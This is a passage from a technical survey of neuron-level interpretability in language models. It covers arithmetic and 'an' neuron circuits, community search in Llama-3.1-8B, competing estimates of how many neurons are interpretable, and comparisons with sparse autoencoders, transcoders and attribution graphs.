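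These ablations shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's choice. In the test where they had the largest effect, BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite tests of knowledge neuron edits on facts in other models, which succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The word "knowledge" is easier to dispute than Dai and colleagues' finding that some neurons influence particular answers, but neither study shows that such a small group is enough to produce the answer.

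### Neurons for addition

Arithmetic is a more complete example. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found small sets of neurons that carry out arithmetic heuristics, such as detecting that one of the numbers lies in a certain range. A single heuristic cannot give the answer, but it can rule out many wrong answers, and several together might leave only one.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that adds numbers whether or not the question looks like arithmetic. They used sums such as "6+8=" and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?"

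To find where the model combines the two inputs, they used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one chosen piece of information, such as the starting month:

1. Take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. Choose k directions and store them as the columns of a matrix R.
3. While the model processes the first prompt, replace the part of the residual stream that lies along these directions with the corresponding part from the second prompt. If the two streams are h₁ and h₂, the new one is h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).
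4. Adjust R, leaving the model unchanged, until the model answers as if only the starting month had changed. Here the right answer is "December", two months after October.

The swap should work on new prompts only if the directions encode the starting month and little else. The researchers ran the same search at every layer for the number of months to add and for the answer. At the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping either input worked over 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that block, swapping the starting month worked far less often and swapping the answer worked almost perfectly, so the model combines the inputs in this block.

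They then looked for neurons in the block that write to the answer's directions. For a neuron with write vector w, they divided the length of Rᵀw by the length of w. This score is 1 if w lies entirely within those directions, and would be about 0.06 for a random vector with the 16 directions they used for addition. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4.

Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other 14,308 neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers, so the group probably lacks a few neurons. The neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28, except for one neuron for hours.

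The shared neurons suggest that the model answers the question about August by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to "February". Copying between tasks supports this. When the researchers copied the part of the stream that carries the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114, and never answered with a month.

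The 28 neurons form clusters, each of which keeps track of the sum in cycles of a certain length, or period. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster is like a clock hand. If the period is T, a sum of n puts the hand at an angle of 360° × n/T.

| Period | Angle for 22 | Angle for 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79° | 83° |
| 10 | 72° | 108° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° |
| 2 | 0° | 180° |

The write vectors of the neurons in a cluster are arrows on its clock face. Each neuron's activation sets the length of its arrow and whether it is reversed, and the arrows add up to a hand that points to the correct angle. The clock with period 100 has a different angle for every number below 100, but 22 and 23 are less than 4 degrees apart on it. On the clock with period 2, they are on opposite sides. When the researchers ablated only the two neurons with period 2, the model assigned more probability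 to neighbouring answers, such as an odd number when the correct sum is even.

In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of these 28 neurons respond to one input through the gate reading and to the other through the up reading, though none do so for plain sums. For example, in questions about hours, one neuron's gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The activation is the product of the two readings, so it depends on both numbers.

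Clocks and heuristics may describe similar neurons, since a neuron with period 10 would look like a rule about last digits when examined alone. The study covers one model and only questions that require adding. No one yet knows how later layers turn 14 into "February".

### Finding groups without choosing a task

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups that recur in ordinary text, and worked out afterwards what each group does. They call these groups communities. The search has four steps:

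1. **Attribution.** For each of 10 million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, calculate each neuron's activation times gradient for the model's most likely next token. Ignore the sign and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. **Linking.** Connect two neurons if they appear together among these top neurons much more often than chance would predict. Two neurons that make the list on 1,000 and 2,000 of the 10 million prompts should coincide on only 0.2 prompts by chance, so even a few shared prompts are notable. Two that each make it on 2 million should coincide 400,000 times.
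3. **Clustering.** Divide the resulting network into tightly connected groups with a standard algorithm called Leiden. Do this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the groups of up to 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top neurons on more than 20% of prompts.
4. **Testing.** Ablate neurons on another 10 million prompts and measure the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

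The testing step applies three conditions to a community in some or all of the layers it spans. For the community to count as necessary, setting its neurons to zero must change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). For it to count as sufficient within those layers, setting all the other neurons there to zero, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction very little (at most 0.2), and setting the community to zero along with those other neurons must again change it by at least 0.7. Without this last condition, a community could seem sufficient just because its layers did not matter for the prompt.

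To check the first step, the researchers applied the same attribution score to the addition tasks. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had found for sums and 14 of the 15 they had found for weekdays. More than nine times out of ten, 40 neurons chosen at random would include none of the 28.

The search produced thousands of communities that passed the tests on some prompts. A few examples show their range.

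| What the community does | Neurons | Prompt | Likeliest next token | With the community ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are | is |
| Detects plural "-s" | 9 | Finally, some NGOs | are | leaders |
| Multiplies | 42 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 | 43 |
| Promotes "each" in "each other" | 6 | farmers often come together to help | each | their |

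### Six neurons for "an"

The community for words after "an" has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To see how consistently it works, Shilov and colleagues used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. The table shows the median KL divergence after each ablation.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
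| The six in the community | 4.99 |
| All except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the community it is "crucial". The model can complete some phrases without the community. After "to give you an", for example, it can predict "example" from the rest of the phrase.

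Just six neurons can stand in for the 86,016 in their six layers. But the other 26 layers and all the attention blocks were still working, so the six neurons do not choose the word by themselves. Oddly, removing only these six did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, apparently because some of the other neurons push the prediction in the wrong direction once the six are gone.

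To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They set every other neuron in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones, so that no other neuron in those layers could compensate for a missing one.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
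| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the result on its own, but removing it changes little when the other five neurons are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and several different combinations of them are enough to produce it.

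Redundancy like this can arise even if no neuron changes its output when another is removed. Suppose words starting with a vowel and words starting with a consonant are equally likely without the group, and each of six neurons adds 2 points to the scores of the vowel words. With all six, the chance of a consonant is 0.0006%. Removing one neuron raises it only to 0.005%, but removing five raises it to 12% and removing all six raises it to 50%. The real neurons are in the first half of the network and act partly through later layers, so their effects are probably more complicated.

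Earlier work had also found redundancy among neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) searched for pairs of knowledge neurons where suppressing either one has little effect but suppressing both makes the right answer much less likely. But not all groups have this redundancy. In a community of neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

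### How much the communities cover

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts. That falls to 8.7% when the same community must pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. A community of 16 neurons or fewer passed on 6.7% of the prompts. When a community passes, its few neurons account for what certain layers contribute to the prediction, but not necessarily for the whole prediction.

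Some communities will pass the tests by luck, because the search tries many of them in many combinations of layers. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer and repeated the tests, in a smaller run that used one million prompts for discovery. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities are clearly better than chance, but the 10.3% should be judged against a baseline above zero.

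In the same run, ranking neurons by activation alone in the first step gave a coverage of less than 3%, no better than shuffling. Dai et al. and Yin et al. also found that neurons chosen with gradients had much larger effects than neurons chosen by activity. Activity is easy to record, but it seems to be a poor way to find the neurons that a prediction depends on.

A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. It labelled 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as suppressing particular tokens. Only 3% concerned grammar, but these covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. This is because grammatical choices come up often. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

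The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, or the search may have missed their groups. The search favours frequent behaviours because rare ones provide too few prompts for links to form. At each setting, the clustering puts every neuron in just one group, although a neuron may belong to several. Attribution and ablation apply only to the last token of the prompt. If some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" where they appear and others add them at the equals sign, the search can find only the second set.

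## How many neurons can be understood

Estimates of the share of neurons a person can understand range from under 2% to over 90%. The low estimates date from 2023 and the high ones from late 2026. The models, the tests and the unit being counted all changed in between, so progress explains only part of the gap.

### The low estimates

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports the most discouraging ratings. The model studied was a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP block. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

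The researchers suspected that many neurons that look single-purpose in their top examples respond to a mix of things at lower activations. So they divided each neuron's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled excerpts from all of them, giving weak activations as much weight as strong ones. One of the researchers then scored the samples without knowing which came from neurons and which from sparse autoencoder features. For each unit, this researcher first decided on an interpretation, then gave points on five criteria.

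| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit | 0 to 5 |
| Fit with the tokens that the unit promotes | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because a unit with a perfect score on the third item cannot earn the point for the fourth. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not guess what it represented. The median autoencoder feature scored 12.

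The sample was small, at 412 intervals from 162 units, and there was only one annotator. An automatic test also favoured features over neurons, though less strongly. A Claude model read a description of when a unit fires, then had to distinguish the tokens that unit promotes from random ones. It was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for features, compared with 50% for guessing. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to other models, because this one had only one layer and 512 neurons, which left very little room for specialised neurons.

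OpenAI tested a much larger model, GPT-2 XL, the same year. Only 1.7% of its neurons had a description that scored above 0.7, meaning that GPT-4 could use the description to predict the neuron's activations well. The number of understandable neurons could be higher, since a neuron could score low because its description was poor, or lower, since a wrong description could still score well.

### One main job for each pole

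Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, had come to nearly the opposite view by October 2026. Preliminary audits at Goodfire of Qwen3-32B, a model with ordinary gated neurons and no experts, estimated that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and the auditors could not yet make sense of the remaining 2 to 4%. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. It presents its view as a working hypothesis and the percentages as rough indications.

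Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons, the two poles could have different jobs. Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, since the two poles have opposite effects on the stream. But it makes the 90% hard to compare with the 2023 figures, which were for whole neurons in models without gating.

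Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself", without the link through "diy", would call the neuron polysemantic.

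Other neurons may seem to mix unrelated functions only because of limitations in the tools. One neuron that responded to mentions of the Titanic also seemed to respond in unrelated contexts, but in many of these the next word was "boat". The tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it could not detect this pattern.

Some of the evidence comes from image models. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network they studied most. Cammarata trained versions with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced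 unrelated concepts to share them, the smaller networks should have had more neurons with arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

In the essay, Cammarata also retracts a famous example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This removes an influential piece of evidence for superposition in image models, but it is little evidence of how often language models use superposition.

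### Why a neuron might mix things

A neuron that covers several related things can still be interpreted, but an arbitrary mixture is harder because knowing one of the neuron's uses doesn't help a reader guess the others. There are two theoretical arguments about which kind to expect.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. They trained models in which neurons mostly fired one at a time, so no concept could be spread over several neurons, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its inputs are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise narrows the next token only to three possibilities. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always narrows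 the next token to two possibilities, which gives a lower average error.

The middle column below shows this case. The last column changes the example so that A and B are followed by the same token.

| The neuron fires on | Error, four different next tokens | Error, A and B share a next token |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the original example, training does not favor any pair of features over another, so the mixture could be arbitrary. When two features have similar consequences, grouping them is clearly better. Real features often have similar consequences, since text about different kinds of car tends to continue in similar ways. When a network has too few neurons, training therefore favors the coarse but sensible groups that Cammarata reports, although arbitrary groups may still form.

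The second argument is that superposition is unlikely among neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP blocks, because the stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons and all the attention blocks write to a stream with 4,096 entries. Using superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites evidence from a trained model, in which VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

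If Linsefors is right, the best-known reason to expect unreadable neurons disappears. The single-neuron example remains, because it never depended on superposition.

### Testing the neurons of one model

Tigges and colleagues published the technical companion to Cammarata's essay in November 2026. They name three ways neurons could have been a hopeless unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or no description might be precise enough to predict when they fire. They test all three on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose neurons are divided into experts.

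The first test removes weak activations. For each token, the selected experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the right token about 94% of the probability it gave before. But the damage could be uneven, because the average would rise by the same amount if one token in 20 lost more than two thirds of its probability and the others stayed the same.

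To find out what roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped its strong firings with similar connections into what they call modes. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model handles them through the same connections. Most neurons have either one mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

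For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers checked in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judging model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
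- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because it tests whether the description is good enough for the rest of the model to use. However, the 73% is a share of the loss increase that a perfect simulation of the neuron's strong firings could undo. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, recovering 73% undoes about 0.0058, or 58% of the whole increase.

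### From what fires a neuron to what it adds

In Part 1 of their study for the Anthropic Fellows program, Shone and Dunlap respond to the objection that neurons are polysemantic. They judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work looked at the texts that make it fire.

The "John" neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, because it activates on both password cracking and the Gospels, which have almost nothing in common. But it adds the same vector in both contexts, which promotes "John". Later blocks receive only what the neuron adds, so it has the same function for them in both contexts.

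A neuron's output could still be a mixture if its write vector promoted two unrelated sets of words. The researchers read write vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since refined the J-lens by discarding noisy text positions.

One objection is that representations change from layer to layer. If a direction that means "John" in layer 28 meant something else in layer 15, each layer would need its own dictionary. Researchers tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This means they can compare the write vectors of neurons that are far apart in the network.

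The last objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Switching neurons off confirmed this, since the model usually got a fact wrong only when many neurons were changed. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

Judging neurons by their outputs makes many of them look simpler, but someone monitoring a model also needs to know when a neuron will fire, and they can't work that out just from knowing that it adds "John". The 1% figure also depends on how the researchers read the vectors. A short list of top words can leave out weaker groups of words in the same vector, which methods that split write vectors into channels do find.

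The table separates what each of the three studies measured from the broader conclusion drawn from it.

| Study | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | How many poles seemed to have one main job in preliminary audits | Networks do not pack unrelated concepts together for lack of room |
| Tigges and colleagues, ablation | The rise in average loss without weak expert activations | The strong activations are the ones worth explaining |
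| Tigges and colleagues, descriptions | How well other models detect, simulate and trigger strong firings | A short description covers a neuron's important functions |
| Shone and Dunlap | How often a neuron's output combined two unrelated concepts | Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs can still be readable |

### More neurons in larger models

The ablation result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai tested whether it holds in others. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises.

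| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the smallest share in Gemma 3, 21.5%, is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. One reason is that they left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons as kept, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12%. The model is still sparser than the Gemma models by this measure, but by less than the 7.8% figure suggests.

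Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A component called the router decides which experts process each token, so an expert's neurons receive only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

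These findings are a reason not to call large models sparse without specifying whether this refers to the share or the number of neurons needed. They are weaker evidence against the claim that individual neurons can be understood, because a neuron with one clear function may be needed on many tokens, and a model may need many such neurons at once. In every model family, the number of neurons needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Testing Cammarata's 90% figure would require labeling neurons, and inneratom-ai had announced such a study but had not published it by the end of November.

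### Weak activations

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which together make up 6% of tokens. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across the whole range because they expected to find the mixtures at lower activations. Some of the disagreement between 2023 and 2026 may therefore come from which activations the researchers examined.

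Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and a Titanic neuron whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. In both cases, the weak activations broaden the concept the neuron responds to without making it incoherent. In image models, by contrast, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that inputs that activate a neuron less strongly often differ from those that activate it most strongly and cannot be predicted from them.

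The ablation is the best reply to this objection. If the weak activations mattered much to the model's predictions, removing 92.2% of them should have raised the loss by much more. But the ablation compares neurons with each other on each token, while the 97th percentile compares a neuron's activation with its other activations. A neuron whose activations are always small might never be among the strongest 320, in which case the ablation would remove all its activations, even the strongest. The small increase in loss shows that such neurons matter little on average, but not that their weak activations have the same meaning as their strong ones.

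Some weak activations may also matter for particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which occur when the gate and up readings are both negative. These activations are usually small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will discard many of them.

### Random text as a comparison

Passages that activate a neuron are easy to tell from random text if the neuron responds to something rare. Few random passages mention any American state, so the description "American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", even if the neuron did not respond to the other 49 states. Many descriptions could therefore be too broad despite the 95% figure.

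The figure would also look worse in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge using the description misclassifies 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, of which only about one would be correct. Such a detector can help to shortlist passages, but someone would have to check nearly everything it flagged.

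The simulation test answers part of this objection. Predicting a neuron's activations one token at a time is harder than recognising the right passage, and the 73% would be unlikely if most descriptions were badly wrong. However, the test covers only the regions where the neuron fires strongly. In synthesis, if a description yields text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens did, it has identified something the neuron responds to, but it may omit other things that the neuron also responds to.

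A better comparison would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron said to respond to Colorado. The false positives would show how broad the neuron's concept is.

### Who decides what one job is

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Responding to similar idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two. For the sets examined more closely, Cammarata also considered the stricter question of whether a neuron's strong activations form an arbitrary mixture. In these small samples, the share of neurons whose strong activations were not arbitrary was closer to 97%.

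Liu and colleagues got a very different result in *NeuronScope* by splitting each neuron's activations into semantic groups. Their method produced an average of about five descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, it separated text about causes from certain uses of prepositions. Cammarata might have counted some of these groups as variants of one job, and the method also splits groups that are hard to tell apart. The two results can both be accurate, because a method designed to separate activations will find more jobs than one designed to find what they have in common.

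Recursive generalization makes it harder to judge whether a neuron is understood, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing only because each step is short. Researchers can test the explanation by following a neuron through training and checking whether its uses appear in order. Cammarata has done this for some neurons, including the least legible ones in a retrained InceptionV1, and reports that their new uses were close to their existing ones. Predicting a neuron's next use before it appears would be a harder test.

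Judges also need a baseline for comparison. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), refers to a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The study found apparent responses to human emotions because its analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, trained an autoencoder on its activations, and still found many features that responded to a single token such as "span" or "file".

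An estimate that 90% of poles have a single function would be much more informative if the same judge also assessed random directions. Annotators in the BERT study found patterns in the top sentences for random directions 82% of the time. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of modes. The natural next step for the audits behind the 90% estimate is to have several people label a mixture of real poles and random directions without knowing which is which.

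### Text that the corpus lacks

In practice, people often read a model's neurons to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the value of Goodfire's results therefore depends on the choice of text. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on the unusual inputs that cause trouble.

The post suggests testing several kinds of text, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), system prompts, and "glitch tokens", which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely. It also suggests testing patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. For instance, one could invent a small random system with hidden states, give the model a list of observations from it, and ask the model to predict the next one. The answer could not be in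 the training data, so neurons that only recognise familiar phrases should be of little help.

Goodfire's synthesis test partly addresses this, because it finds strong activations outside the corpus. But the writer works from the description, so it will write more extreme versions of what the description already covers and is unlikely to produce an unrelated jailbreak that activates the same neuron. Searching directly for inputs that activate a neuron but do not fit its description would be more useful, and researchers could start with the kinds of text on the list.

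The post proposes that a successful explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. By that standard, learning that a Colorado neuron fired on a question about Denver is worth very little.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within 2.9%. Even if every neuron had one job and an accurate ten-word description, a full account of one token would take almost 2.9 million words. Attribution can shorten this, because a few hundred neurons often account for most of the MLP blocks' contribution to a narrow task. The description would still leave out whatever attention contributes.

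Some mechanisms are also hard to recognize from descriptions of their individual neurons. For example, an accurate description of one of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B might be "responds to sums that end in 3 or 4". A person could read all 28 such descriptions without noticing that the neurons work together like a set of clocks.

Defenders of neurons can reply that any unit of analysis would have this problem, since a program's behaviour also depends on how its lines interact. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts partly supports them. Recalling a fact takes many neurons, but most of them make sense individually and have a recognisable connection to the fact. However, this evidence is about recall, where one would expect to find related concepts. Nobody has yet shown that a set of readable neurons provides a readable explanation of longer reasoning, where the model combines many intermediate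 results over hundreds of tokens.

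## Comparison with learned features

The main alternative to neurons is learned features, which are units trained to be readable. A more recent approach keeps the neurons but trains the model so that each neuron has only a few connections.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector x from inside the model, such as the residual stream after some layer, as a combination of a few features. Its encoder gives each feature an activation:

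f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and training sets the matrices along with the constants b and c. For Pythia-70M, where these vectors have 512 entries, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each. Training minimises

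‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero.

The five arrows that store five concepts in two numbers show why the penalty helps. The second arrow is the vector (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder could describe it with one feature for each axis, with activations of 0.31 and 0.95, or with a single feature along the arrow, with an activation of 1. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the activations add up to 1.26 with two features and 1 with one, so training favours the single feature. If a model stores concepts in superposition, an autoencoder can therefore recover directions that can't be found by looking at any single entry of the vector.

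### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the model, but not how an MLP block computes it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives another feature after the next MLP block. The first feature's influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a measurement on one text may not hold on another. The measurement would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

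A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole block. It takes the block's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on activity. A transcoder is therefore an MLP block itself, made of ordinary ReLU neurons, but much wider than the original and with few of them active at once. The direct contribution of one feature to a later feature at the same position is

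(activation of the earlier feature) × (its write vector · the later feature's read vector)

The second factor is the same for every text. Multiplying a feature's read vector by the model's token vectors also shows which tokens would activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

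Like transcoder features, the model's own neurons have fixed read and write vectors, so fixed connections are an advantage of transcoders over autoencoders but not over neurons. Any reason to prefer transcoders to neurons must be based on how readable the units are and how few are needed.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear many times in a row. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens such chains. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

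ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) holds what they write to layer ℓ. For a prompt about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use a trained CLT. A full replacement model replaces the MLP blocks at every layer with the CLT's imitations of their outputs. A local replacement model also adds back the error at each point, so its output on the chosen prompt exactly matches the original model's. Researchers at Anthropic used local replacement models to draw attribution graphs, which show how features lead to an output. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. With the attention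 weights and normalisation divisors held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's initial in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

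In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. The graph captured that the model handles the last digit separately, but it did not capture every detail.

Open tools now draw such graphs for smaller models. For example, the Circuit Tracer library supports Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B, among others, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

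### Are the features more readable than neurons?

Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable units from Pythia-70M were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Autoencoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
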